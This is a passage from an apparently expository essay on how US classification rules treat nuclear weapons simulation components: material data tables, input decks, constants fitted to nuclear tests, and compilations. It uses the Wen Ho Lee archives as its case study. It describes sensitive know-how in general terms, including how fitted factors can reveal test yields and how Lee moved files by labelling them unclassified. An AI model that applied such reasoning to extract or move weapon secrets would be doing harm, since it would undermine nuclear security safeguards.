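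The entry for 2005 or 2006 supports the same conclusion. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Classification Guidance for Equation of State* declassified data for the "monobismuthide compounds" of actinides, the group of heavy elements that includes uranium and plutonium. These compounds contain one bismuth atom for each actinide atom. They interest solid-state physicists, and presumably no one would use them in a bomb. The bulletin dates the decision to March 8, 2006, but the Federation of American Scientists' index of released memoranda, *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions*, dates it exactly a year earlier.

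The last row comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Issues More Declassification Decisions* (2021), which quotes the decision's technical wording. The decision is probably the memorandum on "certain equations of state" dated April 4, 2018, in the federation's index. Another entry for the same day reads "Declassification of [DELETED]", so the public can learn that the department declassified something, but not what.

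In 1997, a Department of Energy policy review group proposed that equations of state stay classified for elements with atomic numbers above 89. Those for elements 89 and below would become unclassified unless they were already classified and in use for weapon design. The department evidently didn't adopt the proposal in full, since it was still releasing data for elements 72 to 89 in 2018.

### Regions of a table and the results of a run

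Several of these decisions classify only part of a material's table, so the government may publish a metal's behavior at low pressure but classify its behavior at higher pressure. A 1998 decision on the U.S. Department of Energy list released certain experiments with explosives and strong shocks, unless they drove materials into "classified regions" of their equations of state. An experimenter could therefore do both unclassified and classified work with the same equipment and metal, depending on the pressure the explosive produced.

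When only part of a data table is classified, someone could extrapolate from the public part to the classified part. The Department of Energy review group would have classified any analysis that uses properties from the unclassified range to determine properties in the classified one. Under that rule, public data and a public method could produce a classified result. The rule would be hard to enforce outside the government, since the data and methods are available to anyone with the right training.

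Simulation results can also reveal a table. A reader who knows a cell's density and energy and can see the calculated pressure has recovered one entry of the equation of state, and a long run contains millions of such values. The old DOE topic list therefore classified results that reveal equations of state or opacities.

The 1993 fusion release applied the same idea to laboratory capsules, the small fuel pellets that lasers compress. It opened most information about them, but allowed only certain totals, averages and other limited outputs from calculations with classified codes. LASNEX, which simulates laser fusion, is one such code. According to the Federation of American Scientists' index, the department declassified output from LASNEX in April 2018, on the same day as the decision on equations of state.

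### Data files in the Lee case

Four sets of tables in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico indictment show how these distinctions worked on actual files.

File 5 contained classified and unclassified equation-of-state and opacity files for use in design codes, and the archive as a whole was classified Secret. The indictment states that the data were in ASCII, a plain-text format that any computer can read. This makes a leak more useful, because the recipient wouldn't need the laboratory's software to read the data. File 5 also shows that not all the equation-of-state and opacity data used in design codes are secret, since the prosecution itself called some of the files unclassified.

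The indictment describes the equation-of-state and opacity files in File 7 as classified. It states that File 7 "also contains the neutron cross section data files", but not whether those were classified. The omission is consistent with their being unclassified, since nearly all nuclear data had been public for three decades when Lee assembled the archive, but it doesn't prove it. Elsewhere the indictment explicitly identifies unclassified files as unclassified, and it doesn't do so here. The laboratory might have adjusted the cross sections to agree with weapon tests, or averaged them into energy groups for weapons work, and either could have made them sensitive.

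File 19 was much smaller and held fourteen files. Two of them, an equation-of-state file and an opacity file, were Secret. The indictment lists no design code or input deck in the archive and doesn't describe the other twelve files, but it still treats disclosure of the archive as a serious danger to national security. A table can therefore be Secret without a program to read it or a weapon to apply it to.

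Tape N, which Lee made in 1997, held a single equation-of-state table, developed that year for "a special material used in a specific Primary design". It is the clearest example of a table tied to a particular weapon design. Even someone who couldn't interpret the numbers would learn something from knowing which material the designers chose. The tape as a whole was Secret, but it also contained the newest design code for primaries and an input deck for a modern device, so its classification doesn't show how the laboratory classified the table by itself. The table was in binary, which people can't read directly, unlike the plain text of File 5.

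File 4 in the archives also included Secret equation-of-state "parameter files", which probably held constants for a formula instead of a grid of pressures. A short list of constants can carry as much information as a large table, since a program can use it to calculate all the table's entries.

### Why cross sections and equations of state differ

Civilian demand explains much of the difference. Nobody can design a power reactor without knowing how neutrons interact with uranium, and after 1954 the government wanted American companies to build reactors. A cross section measured on a small sample at room temperature is also useful for a reactor, a hospital or a weapon, because squeezing a metal hardly affects how its nuclei react with neutrons, and heating it mainly blurs the resonances, which a program can allow for. The government therefore couldn't release the data for one use only. Equations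 of state are easier to divide, because an engineer who studies car crashes or drilling never needs data at the pressures inside a nuclear explosion.

But equations of state and opacities also have civilian users, including astronomers, planetary scientists and fusion researchers. Their needs led the department to release some data, such as the average opacities of 1993, though it withheld the detailed opacities of heavy elements.

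Outsiders' ability to get the same numbers is probably just as important. A university with an accelerator can measure many cross sections, and the close agreement between countries' values at Geneva showed that secrecy had not kept other countries from learning them. But measuring a metal at the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion used to require a nuclear test. The Department of Energy review group observed that information obtained in such an exotic way might stay protectable for a long time, even though it concerns facts of nature.

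That advantage shrinks as laboratories improve. The review group noted that the ability to measure and calculate opacities was spreading, and suggested classifying actinide opacities only at temperatures above those that laboratory experiments could reach. In 2014 Livermore scientists published measurements of diamond compressed to 50 megabars with a giant laser. Such experiments may help explain why the department could release data above 10 megabars for some heavy elements, although its reasons aren't public.

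Difficulty of measurement doesn't fully explain which data were restricted. Accelerator laboratories could have measured the lithium cross sections well before 1961. The plutonium limit of 1989 is also far too low to reflect the difficulty of reaching high pressures. A press small enough to hold in one hand can squeeze a speck of metal to more than a megabar, though most laboratories have no plutonium to put in it.

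Relevance to weapons best explains the later decisions, including why plutonium had a lower limit than the elements beyond it, why the 1983 decision depended on whether the data would help a designer, and why the bismuth compounds could be released at any pressure. But relevance alone would imply that plutonium's cross sections are secret, and ENDF/B publishes them. A table seems most likely to stay classified when it covers weapon materials or conditions and outsiders would also struggle to produce an equivalent.

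Even that rule leaves out some tables of ordinary materials. The review group recommended that every classified equation of state and opacity used in weapon design calculations stay secret, whatever the element, because the numbers "may embody empirical information" from comparisons with classified experiments. Two tables for the same common metal could then have different classifications if one came from published shock measurements and the other from a modeller who had adjusted the constants until a simulated weapon behaved like a real one.

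## Input decks: when a problem description is classified

An input deck for a real weapon is easier to classify than a table of material data, because it states the weapon's dimensions, materials and starting conditions directly. The U.S. Department of Energy booklet for document reviewers lists dimensions, materials, drawings and the amounts of nuclear fuel among its examples of sensitive design information.

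A reader can learn the design from an input deck without running it. The program needs the boundaries of each material before it can start calculating, so the deck has to give them as numbers. Readers can also work out some facts that the deck leaves out, such as mass, which is density times volume. If a deck describes an aluminium plate 20 centimetres square and half a centimetre thick, with a density of 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre, the plate's mass must be 540 grams.

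The deck for a finished weapon also describes the design that its designers chose after using a code to try many possibilities. Someone who obtains only the code still has to search for a design.

In *Statement for the Record* (2000), Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh told two Senate committees that Lee's tapes included "electronic blueprints of the exact dimensions and geometry" of American weapons. They had a reason to use strong language, because they were defending the prosecution after a widely criticized plea agreement, but the phrase fits the indictment's definition of an input deck. An input deck is not an exact match for a blueprint, since a factory would also need tolerances and assembly instructions, which a simulation can often do without.

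### Public decks for nuclear experiments

Input decks are not automatically classified, and some public ones describe objects made of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Many of these are for MCNP, a Los Alamos transport program that follows simulated particles one at a time, using random sampling to determine what happens to each. According to *MCNP and the Monte Carlo Method* (2000), an MCNP input file specifies the geometry, the materials and their cross sections, the particle source, the desired results, and any techniques for reducing statistical noise. It therefore contains much the same kinds of information as a weapon deck.

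One common use of MCNP is criticality safety, the work of making sure that stored or processed nuclear material can't start a chain reaction by accident. The program estimates a ratio, *k*:

*k* = neutrons in one generation / neutrons in the generation before

At *k* = 1, the chain reaction just sustains itself. At *k* = 0.95 it dies away, so 100 neutrons become 95 after one generation and about 60 after ten. Engineers check how far to trust the calculated value by running the program on experiments with known outcomes.

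The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Criticality Safety Benchmark Evaluation Project (ICSBEP) Handbook* (2025) collects such experiments from laboratories around the world. It has more than 84,000 pages and gives specifications for 5,184 arrangements of material at, near or below the critical point. In one from 2024, American experimenters combined plates of highly enriched uranium with polyethylene and sodium chloride. Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, evaluated the results.

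Each entry follows a standard format, with a description of the experiment, an analysis of its uncertainties, a model for others to simulate, and sample calculations (Percher, 2025). The model has to be exact, because two laboratories can compare their programs only if they simulate the same object. Percher, Bess and colleagues (2026) count 805 plutonium configurations and 1,455 of highly enriched uranium, so a deck isn't secret just because it gives precise dimensions or includes a weapon material.

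Los Alamos has gone further and published files for users to run or adapt. Frankle (1999) describes a set of 91 MCNP benchmark files, including one for Godiva, a bare sphere of highly enriched uranium. The laboratory's primer for safety engineers, *Criticality calculations with MCNP*, supplies basic input files that readers can modify for their own problems. According to the primer, readers should be able to handle 80 to 90 percent of the situations that normally arise in a nuclear facility.

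A weapon designer's MCNP deck for a plutonium object could look much like one of these benchmarks, but the deck records design choices that nobody could find out by measuring plutonium. The benchmark describes an experiment to measure how neutrons behave, which any country with the material could repeat.

Even the benchmarks aren't all freely available. Readers must apply to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency for access to the handbook, and apply again for each new edition.

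### Classified and unclassified files in one archive

Several archives in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico indictment mix decks and related files of different classification levels. In a thermonuclear weapon, the primary sets off the second stage, called the secondary.

| Archive | Unclassified files | Classified files | Level of the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| File 3 | None listed | Eight decks for primaries and secondaries, with specific weapon details | Secret |
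| File 12 | 22 | Three images from simulations of a primary | Confidential |
| File 15 | 42, with shapes, test problems and simulations for explosively formed penetrators | 13, with shapes and yield calculations for a class of primaries | Confidential |
| File 17 | 10 | One Confidential deck for a class of primaries, and one Secret file describing a class of primaries | Secret |

File 3 is the simplest case. The indictment lists only input decks in it, with no program or data library, and the archive was still Secret. The decks were for Code A, whose source code Lee had put in a different archive.

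The explosively formed penetrators in File 15 are weapons in which an explosive charge turns a metal plate into a fast projectile, so simulating them also requires exact shapes, materials and a model of burning explosive. The 13 Confidential files held similar kinds of information, including shapes and calculations, but for nuclear devices, so the difference in classification must come from the object being simulated.

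File 17, an archive of twelve files, was Secret because of one of them, a description of a class of primaries. The input deck in the same archive was only Confidential. The indictment doesn't explain the difference. A written description can include things that a deck leaves out, such as the reasons for a design or how well it works, and that may be why it was classified a level higher.

The images in File 12 show that a simulation's output can also reveal the contents of its deck. An image from the first moment of a run is essentially a drawing of what the deck describes, and later images show how the device behaves.

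A deck can have a higher classification than the program that reads it. The source code of Code H, a program for studying primaries, was Confidential. File 9 was Secret, and it contained four decks for Code H and one for each of two other programs, with no source code listed. At least one of the six decks was therefore probably Secret, although the indictment doesn't identify which.

Mixed archives like these were a natural result of how Los Alamos organized its computers. Staff were allowed to bring unclassified files into the secure part of the network, run them on the classified machines, and send the unclassified results back to the open part. Before they moved a file back, a user with a Q clearance had to verify that it contained nothing classified. An unclassified deck could pass through a secure computer without becoming classified, but the laboratory depended on its users to check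 each file honestly.

### An unclassified program with sensitive input

The division between code and input is clearest with Code C, the unclassified program for comparing bomb tests with predictions. An input file for it on Lee's Tape N held experimental data and simulation results for a specific modern primary.

The other files on the tape suggest how scientists worked. One deck set up a modern primary for Code B, the newest design code for primaries. Another told Code B to produce results that could be compared with data from implosion experiments. A scientist could then put the calculated and measured values into a file for Code C, which compared them.

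The indictment doesn't describe Code C's mathematics, but a program of this kind can be very ordinary. A standard way to measure disagreement between a prediction and an experiment is

*χ*² = Σ (measured − calculated)² / (uncertainty)²

where the sum runs over all the measurements. If a thermometer reads 22 degrees, the forecast was 20 and the uncertainty is 1 degree, that reading adds 4 to the total. A meteorologist could use the same program as a weapon scientist, and publishing it would reveal nothing about either subject.

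The input file, however, shows what happened in the experiments and how closely the design code reproduced it, though it doesn't describe a device as a weapon deck does. Anyone who had the file could compare the numbers in a spreadsheet without using Code C. The indictment doesn't give this file a separate classification level, but it's hard to see how test data on a modern primary could be unclassified.

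The government's summary for the Senate is less clear about the distinction. A chart by Reno and Freeh (2000), in *Nuclear Weapons Restricted Data Downloaded by Dr. Lee onto Portable Tapes*, lists data for "comparing bomb test results with predicted results" under source codes and describes everything on the chart as classified. This seems to contradict the indictment, unless the entry refers to the data that went into Code C and not to the program.

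### What counts as a complete design

In its 2011 order on weapon data, the Department of Energy defined a "complete design" as a compilation that reveals materials, masses, dimensions, contours (the sizes and shapes of the parts) and specifications in enough detail for someone to copy or construct a nuclear weapon. Complete designs belonged to Sigma 18, the access category that the department abolished in August 2026.

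A single stage of a thermonuclear weapon could count as a complete design on its own. Classified pictures could also qualify if the accompanying technical details would let someone reconstruct the engineering drawings. Just seeing a classified display or a weapon component did not require Sigma 18 access, although the department acknowledged that seeing one would be valuable to a country seeking a weapon.

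A detailed deck for a primary could plausibly meet this definition, since it gives the materials and dimensions, from which the masses can be calculated. But the definition doesn't mention input decks, and "specifications" may include manufacturing details that a simulation doesn't need.

A deck that did not describe a complete design could still be Secret Restricted Data. Similarly, under the order, a Secret document lost its Sigma marking if reviewers redacted it to Confidential, but it could remain Restricted Data.

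### Naming the weapon

A deck's classification level may also depend on whether it identifies the weapon. According to the Department of Energy guide to nuclear assembly systems, information about specified weapons often has a different classification level from information about unspecified weapons. A specified weapon is one that a reader can identify from a unique label, such as a warhead or part number, or from the missile or other system that carries it. The term "unspecified weapon" refers to weapons in general.

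Programmers often put a title or comment at the top of an input deck. If the title contains a warhead number, a classifier might have to assign the deck a different classification level, even though the program ignores the title when it runs.

Lee's files partly fit this pattern. The decks with specific weapon details in File 3 were Secret, while the deck for a class of primaries in File 17 was Confidential. But a class of primaries is narrower than weapons in general, and the indictment doesn't give this distinction as the reason for the classification levels.

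### How much a deck has to change

Someone who wants to share a realistic test problem might try to alter a weapon deck until it no longer reveals the design. Converting centimetres to inches, moving the origin or renaming the materials wouldn't work, because the information would stay the same "in substance", which is what derivative classifiers look for. Doubling every length would be little better if a reader could work out the scale factor.

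Splitting the deck into a file of shapes and a file of materials wouldn't help either. Sinkula gives a rule, called the Keystone Principle, that nobody may split classified information into parts that are all unclassified.

Replacing the sensitive materials is more promising, and the 2011 order covers a similar case. The Department of Energy builds mock-ups, called nuclear explosive-like assemblies, that resemble weapons but can't produce a nuclear explosion. Under the order, design drawings of a mock-up counted as a complete design if they identified how its materials differed from the corresponding weapon's. By the same reasoning, a deck with substitute materials would still reveal the weapon if a comment listed the originals. Leaving out the comment might not be enough, because the shapes would remain, and the guide to assembly systems applies the same classifications to models and replicas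 as to real weapons.

Simplifying the geometry is harder to judge. The benchmark files that Frankle describes include one- and two-dimensional versions of an assembly called Bigten. A one-dimensional model can't reproduce the shape of a cylinder, but a modeller can choose the model's dimensions so that the calculated *k* stays close to the measured one. A simplified weapon deck might lose the exact contours and still show how the device works. The DOE's topic list from the 1990s would probably have counted that as design information, which it defined broadly. The list also classified the arrangements, masses, shapes and dimensions of materials suitable for weapons, with no exception for primitive or obsolete designs.

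The closest thing to a general rule on altered decks was the 2011 order's procedural requirement that any modification to the content of existing weapon data be reviewed again and marked appropriately. An altered deck therefore didn't automatically keep its old classification, but its author couldn't assume that the changes had made it unclassified.

No official document released so far gives a threshold, such as a percentage by which dimensions must differ, though the deleted chapters of the guide to assembly systems may contain one. Reviewers left in a table and figure of an unclassified "Multipurpose Test Object", with the material, density and size of each layer. Anyone could turn that table into an input deck, so the department is willing to publish a complete problem description when the object itself is unclassified.

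Any numerical threshold is also worth keeping secret. If the public knew that every released deck had to differ from a real weapon by at least a certain amount, each release would rule out some possible designs, and a reader could combine several releases to narrow down the rest.

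## Constants fitted to nuclear tests inside the code

A programmer can keep a weapon's dimensions out of a program by putting them in the input deck. Test results are harder to keep separate because programmers sometimes use them to adjust the program itself. Code K, a program in the Lee case, calculates the yield of a primary (the energy it releases). According to the indictment in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, the code "contains normalization factors to actual experimentally tested weapons systems".

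A normalization factor is one kind of fitted constant, a number that programmers adjust until a program's results match experiments. File 16, an archive of all of Code K's source code, was Secret even though the indictment lists no input deck or data library in it. Code H also dealt with primaries but was only Confidential, and the indictment mentions no normalization factors in it. Code K's factors might explain the difference, but such factors can't be the only thing that makes a program Secret, since the indictment doesn't mention any in most of the Secret codes.

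### A drag coefficient from three measurements

Adjusting a constant in this way is called calibration. Suppose an engineer puts a model van in a wind tunnel to measure its air resistance. The standard formula for the force is

*F* = ½*ρAv*²*C*

where *ρ* is the density of the air (1.2 kilograms per cubic metre), *A* is the van's frontal area (0.04 square metres) and *v* is the speed of the air. The drag coefficient *C* depends on the van's shape. The engineer has no good theory for it, so it has to come from experiment.

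With these values the formula becomes *F* = *Cx*, where *x* = 0.024*v*². The engineer measures the force at three speeds and chooses the *C* that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

*C* = Σ*Fx* / Σ*x*² = 259.4 / 564.5 ≈ 0.46

| Air speed (metres per second) | Measured force (newtons) | Force calculated with *C* = 0.46 (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
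| 30 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The measurements taken separately would give 0.54, 0.44 and 0.46, so the constant is a compromise, and the fastest run counts for most.

A reader who knows the formula, the area and the constant can calculate the force at other speeds. At 25 metres per second it is about 6.9 newtons, although the engineer never tested that speed. The reader can also learn a little about the shape from the constant. A value of 0.46 is too high for a streamlined teardrop and too low for a flat plate facing the wind, but a ball can have nearly the same value, so nobody could draw the van from it.

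The reader can't recover the three measurements from the constant. Forces of 1.1, 4.4 and 9.9 newtons would also give 0.46, and so would a single measurement of 9.9 newtons at the highest speed. The reader also can't tell how many tests there were, how fast the air was moving or how much the results varied. Nor can the reader tell from the constant that the drag coefficient will rise sharply near the speed of sound, far outside the range of the tests.

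A normalization factor can reveal more. For example, a program might calculate drag from the van's shape and predict 8.0 newtons at 30 metres per second, when the engineer measured 10.0. The engineer then has the program multiply its result by 1.25. Anyone with the program and the van's input deck can run it at that speed and recover the measurement exactly. If the engineer had chosen one factor to fit twenty different vans, the same run would only approximate the measurement.

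The indictment doesn't specify which kind of factor Code K used. If each tested weapon had its own factor, someone with the right deck could recover the measured yield. That alone might justify classifying the program, since the DOE's topic list from the 1990s classified every test yield that the department had not specifically released.

### Knobs

Weapon scientists call some of their adjustable constants "knobs". The most detailed public account comes from a US National Academies committee that in 2008 reviewed the quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), the laboratories' method of judging how far a weapon is from failing and how sure they can be of that. According to the committee's report, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the laboratories used four knobs to represent processes they did not understand in detail. Staff could adjust each one to match important features of underground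 tests and of experiments on similar devices. Together, the four knobs represented the largest gap in the scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

The National Academies' *Glossary* to the same review states, "There is no firm physics in a knob." It separates knobs from "input parameters", such as equations of state and opacities, and from "physical inputs", such as size and shape. These three correspond roughly to the solver, the data library and the input deck. But test results can affect the library too, since scientists may choose the input parameters that best fit underground tests. The chart that Reno and Freeh gave the Senate mentions libraries "reflecting the data collected from actual tests". Test results may have slightly shifted thousands of entries in such a library, and there is no single constant to delete.

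Under the glossary's rules, a knob should keep the same setting throughout a set of baseline calculations. Its setting is then a compromise between several tests, like the van's 0.46. Practice seems to have varied. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) found that the calibration of early weapons codes depended on the specifics of each design, which is closer to the factor of 1.25.

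The tests also gave scientists less data to fit than one would expect from their number. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, reviewed the method for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government. They noted that the United States had conducted about 1,000 underground tests, but that only a few might be relevant to a specific function in a specific type of weapon. The instruments mostly recorded overall quantities such as yield. If a calculated yield is too low, scientists can't tell from the total alone which part of the calculation is wrong.

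Some of the error may come from the program rather than the physics. A mesh with cells that are too large gives a slightly wrong answer, and a scientist who adjusts a constant to match a test may unknowingly be correcting for the mesh. The adjusted constant may then not work with a finer mesh. The 2008 committee warned that the laboratories did not measure such numerical errors separately, so staff could blame a discrepancy on the wrong cause.

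Even the test results can be revised. The National Academies (2009) committee reported that staff re-analysing old tests had found errors in the recorded data and in earlier analyses. The re-analysis led to new baseline models of the weapons in the stockpile. Los Alamos and Livermore had inferred systematically different yields from the same kind of radiochemical evidence.

### How much physics has replaced the knobs

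The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so the laboratories could no longer check a new calibration against a new explosion. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes the plan that followed as a shift from confidence based on tests to "science-based validated simulation". Replacing constants fitted to test data with physical models was an important part of that work.

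In 2005 Eardley and colleagues reported that better physics had reduced one principal knob, and they proposed getting its uncertainty below about 5 percent in all conditions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later announced the first three-dimensional quantitative model of the energy balance inside an exploding weapon. The laboratory called this a step towards predicting a weapon's performance and did not claim that it ended calibration.

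In a review from about 2013, the National Academies reported that code developers could not yet make robust predictions of several key phenomena, including energy flows, without "problem-dependent calibration from experiments". The 2023 committee found that the codes used to design the current stockpile "continue to rely heavily on calibration with underground test data". The codes were not predictive outside the range of those data, and might become invalid if a weapon's design, manufacture or even age changed.

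Conventional high explosives show why progress is slow, and the 2023 committee could discuss them fairly openly. One detailed simulation of about a cubic millimetre of explosive needed roughly a billion cells, and still used a crude model of the burning. Designers can't simulate a whole weapon that way, so they use simpler models with constants fitted to experiments and, increasingly, to detailed simulations. A constant fitted to a detailed simulation may not depend on any test result, unless the simulation was itself calibrated against tests.

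Machine learning could increase the number of fitted constants again. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) plans to run its weapons simulations on the El Capitan supercomputer alongside large machine-learning tools. An AI model's weights are also fitted numbers, so a tool trained on test results would raise the same problem as Code K, with far more constants.

### Removing the constants

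If the constants are what make such a program sensitive, the obvious solution is to delete them and publish the rest. The formula for air resistance is in standard physics textbooks, and without the 0.46 a reader can learn nothing about the van from it.

The Department of Energy policy review of 1997 gives this view some support. The group recommended that codes already classified should stay classified, but that a new code should be classified only if it met at least one of four conditions:

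- it contains weapon design information;
- its developers have normalized it to nuclear tests or other classified experiments;
- it contains classified material properties;
- it uses, or refers to, special methods or combinations of methods that are specific to weapons.

The group reasoned that many research centres now had comparable computers and simulations, and that researchers without clearances could help improve the methods. It only made recommendations, but under them a new code made of general methods could presumably become unclassified once the constants fitted to tests were removed.

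Finding the constants could be difficult. According to the 2013 review, a typical Livermore weapons code had 750,000 to a million lines, plus about three million in shared libraries. Livermore and Los Alamos had no systematic documentation of the physics and algorithms in their codes, and relied on the developers to remember them. A reviewer who found the number 1.25 would have to determine whether it was a unit conversion, a textbook value or the result of a nuclear test, which might be impossible if the person who added it had retired.

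### What the rest of the code reveals

The other view is that the choice of model can be sensitive too. Suppose the engineer deletes the 1.25 from the van program but leaves the line that multiplies the drag by a factor. A reader can still see where the engineer corrected the drag, and that theory alone did not predict it well enough. The reader may also notice that the program ignores the speed of sound, and conclude that the van never goes very fast. In a weapons code, similar clues could reveal which approximations the developers chose, even with every fitted constant removed.

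The government's handling of the knobs fits this view. It lets the public know that there are four of them. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration also released the whole main JASON report, including the 5 percent target, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON on Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties*. But the public version of the 2008 review doesn't identify the four processes and refers readers to a classified annex. The annex may well contain other secrets, so this is only modest evidence that the choice of knobs is classified.

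The 1997 recommendations are stronger evidence. The group wanted theoretical methods for calculating opacity to be unclassified, except for weapon-specific techniques that nuclear tests had "normalized or validated". A technique can pass a test without any adjustment, and then it has no fitted constant to remove, but the fact that it works remains secret. The fourth condition for new codes has a similar effect, because deleting numbers doesn't remove a special method or an unusual combination of ordinary ones.

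In an analysis described in the 2013 review, laboratory staff varied the parameters of a model, the choice of model and the numerical method in a simulation of an implosion. All three noticeably affected the result, but the parameters mattered least. They tested only one code on one problem, and they were studying accuracy, not secrecy. Still, the result suggests that a program without its constants could keep much of what makes it useful.

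The committee later heard that replacing an older equation of state with a more modern one had made some results less accurate, so staff re-examined the newer table. An outsider who picked the newest model from the literature could make the same mistake without noticing.

Some choices of model are uninformative. The public reviews list turbulence and the strength of metals among the difficult problems, so a competent physicist would expect the code to approximate both. Publishing a line of code with a standard approximation for turbulence would reveal very little.

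The constants may be of limited use to another country. The National Academies committee concluded in 2008 that even the American laboratories could certify a new warhead only if its design was "close" to ones they had already tested. A foreign designer working on a very different weapon would have little reason to trust constants fitted to tests of American weapons.

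## Combining the parts: association, compilation and the Wen Ho Lee case

Each part of a weapons simulation can be secret by itself, but American classification rules also cover combinations. Facts that are harmless separately may be secret together, and a large collection may be more sensitive than any single item in it. The Wen Ho Lee case is the obvious place to look for these rules being applied, because Lee gathered weapon codes, material data and input decks into one personal library.

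### Association and compilation

Sinkula describes two rules. One, classification by association, applies when someone combines two or more unclassified facts in a specific way and the result is a classified statement. It also applies when some of the facts are already classified and the combination needs a higher classification level or a more restrictive category.

Similarly, a hotel register is sensitive because it shows which guest is in which room. Anyone in the lobby can learn the names of ten guests, and the ten room numbers are on the doors. But there are 3,628,800 ways to match ten guests to ten rooms, so a stranger with both lists can't tell which match is correct.

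Classification by compilation applies to a whole document that contains many, often similar, pieces of information. Their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value to justify classifying the document, or classifying it at a higher level. For example, the time one hotel guest goes to breakfast is hardly a secret, but a month's record of every guest's comings and goings would be useful to a burglar, even though no single entry matters much.

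Derivative classifiers can handle associations themselves, because the guides already contain the relevant topics. They can classify a compilation only if a guide has a topic that covers it. Otherwise, the Director of the DOE's Office of Classification decides for Restricted Data, and an official with the authority to classify new information decides for ordinary national security information. The rule for compilations is probably stricter because almost any big technical file could look more valuable than its parts, and local classifiers might otherwise disagree constantly.

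Associations and compilations are also marked differently. In a document with portion markings, each portion of an association carries the classification level of the whole association. A compilation never has portion markings. It carries a notice forbidding its use as a source for classifying other documents, because a page copied from it may contain nothing classified.

A document normally takes the classification level of the most sensitive item in it. It takes a higher level when the association or compilation rule applies.

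### Splitting classified information

Sinkula presents the Keystone Principle, the ban on splitting classified information into unclassified parts, as a corollary of association. Suppose the hotel clerk cuts the register down the middle, with names on one half and room numbers on the other. If both halves keep their original order, anyone with both can match each name to its room by position, so the clerk has to keep at least one half locked up.

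The principle seems to conflict with association, in which unclassified facts can become classified when combined. The two are compatible if the principle applies to information that someone has already combined. Facts published separately stay unclassified, but splitting up a classified document that combines them doesn't make the pieces unclassified. By the same logic, a laboratory couldn't release a secret design code by putting its equations in one file and its choice of approximations in another, and calling both unclassified.

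A related access rule in the Department of Energy's 2011 order required a set of documents that together revealed a complete weapon design to carry the Sigma 18 mark as a compilation. If the set was separated, the individual documents no longer needed the mark, but they still needed the protection their own classification required. Splitting the set therefore removed a layer of access control without declassifying anything. This fits the Keystone Principle, since most of the drawings and material lists in a complete design would be classified individually.

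### How Lee copied the files

Lee was born in Taiwan and worked in the weapon design division at Los Alamos from 1980 until December 1998. In the mid-1990s American officials began to suspect that China had obtained secrets about the W-88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and Lee became the main suspect. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), by September 1999 the government had separated the suspected W-88 leak from Lee's file copying and begun a new investigation of it.

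Investigators learned of the copying only after the laboratory had fired Lee in March 1999. They found a notebook in his old office containing a one-page list of computer files. The file names suggested that the files held weapon secrets, but the files had been in a directory on the open part of the laboratory's network, and Lee had recently deleted most of them.

In *Investigation and Prosecution of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, Reno and Freeh (2000) reconstructed how Lee moved the files in 1993 and 1994. He saved them on the secure network with a command that labelled them unclassified, then sent them through a machine that scientists used to return unclassified work to the open network. His own computer had no tape drive, so he used a colleague's in another division to copy the files onto portable cartridges.

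The work took nearly 40 hours over 70 days. The collection totaled more than 800 megabytes, or about 400,000 printed pages. By 1997 the laboratory allowed scientists to attach tape drives to secure computers, and Lee made the last tape, Tape N, directly. Investigators could not find seven of the ten tapes.

### The nineteen archives

Lee grouped most of the files into 19 archives. The indictment, filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, describes 15 as Secret Restricted Data and four as Confidential Restricted Data. A dash in the table means the indictment lists nothing of that kind.

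| File | Programs | Material data | Decks, results and other files | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code A for a Cray supercomputer | – | – | Secret |
| 2 | Code A for a Sun workstation | – | Decks for test problems | Secret |
| 3 | – | – | Eight decks for Code A | Secret |
| 4 | Codes C, D and F | Equation-of-state parameters | 23 decks for primaries | Secret |
| 5 | – | Equations of state, opacities | – | Secret |
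| 6 | – | – | One deck and two test problems for Code G | Secret |
| 7 | – | Equations of state, opacities, cross sections | – | Secret |
| 8 | Code H | – | – | Confidential |
| 9 | – | – | Six decks for Codes C, H and K | Secret |
| 10 | File 1 and supporting libraries | – | – | Secret |
| 11 | Code H | – | – | Confidential |
| 12 | – | – | Images of a simulated primary; 22 unclassified files | Confidential |
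| 13 | Code G and data-reading routines | – | – | Secret |
| 14 | Code G, libraries and utilities | – | – | Secret |
| 15 | – | – | Shapes and yield calculations for primaries; 42 unclassified files | Confidential |
| 16 | Code K | – | – | Secret |
| 17 | – | – | One deck and one description of primaries; ten unclassified files | Secret |
| 18 | Code I and its libraries | – | Decks for Codes I and B; link files | Secret |
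| 19 | – | One equation-of-state file, one opacity file | Twelve files not described | Secret |

Seven archives contain programs but no data or decks, and five of those are Secret. All three archives that list only material data are Secret, as are four of the six with only decks, results or descriptions. An archive could therefore be Secret even if it held only one of the three kinds of file.

Three archives mix different kinds of file. File 2 has a program and test problems for it. The program lacks some of the physics in the supercomputer version, but it runs on a Sun workstation without changes. File 18 has the complete source code of a program for designing primaries, the routines needed to compile and run it, decks for two codes, and link files that bring together designs from the two codes. Only File 4 has all three of programs, material data and decks, and its 23 decks are by far the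 largest set in any archive.

File 10 combines material differently. It contains a copy of File 1, along with 19 smaller archives of supporting software that handles jobs such as reading the input, managing memory and drawing graphics for Code A. Most large scientific programs need software for these jobs. Some of the supporting software in File 10 might well have been unclassified on its own, but the indictment gives only one classification level for the whole archive.

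Lee combined the parts more thoroughly on the tapes. Tape N held the source code and libraries of the newest program for primaries, an equation-of-state table and three input files. Tape H, one of the seven missing tapes, held Files 2, 3 and 7, which together contained a workstation version of Code A, eight decks written for Code A, and a set of material data. The indictment doesn't establish that the workstation version could read those data files.

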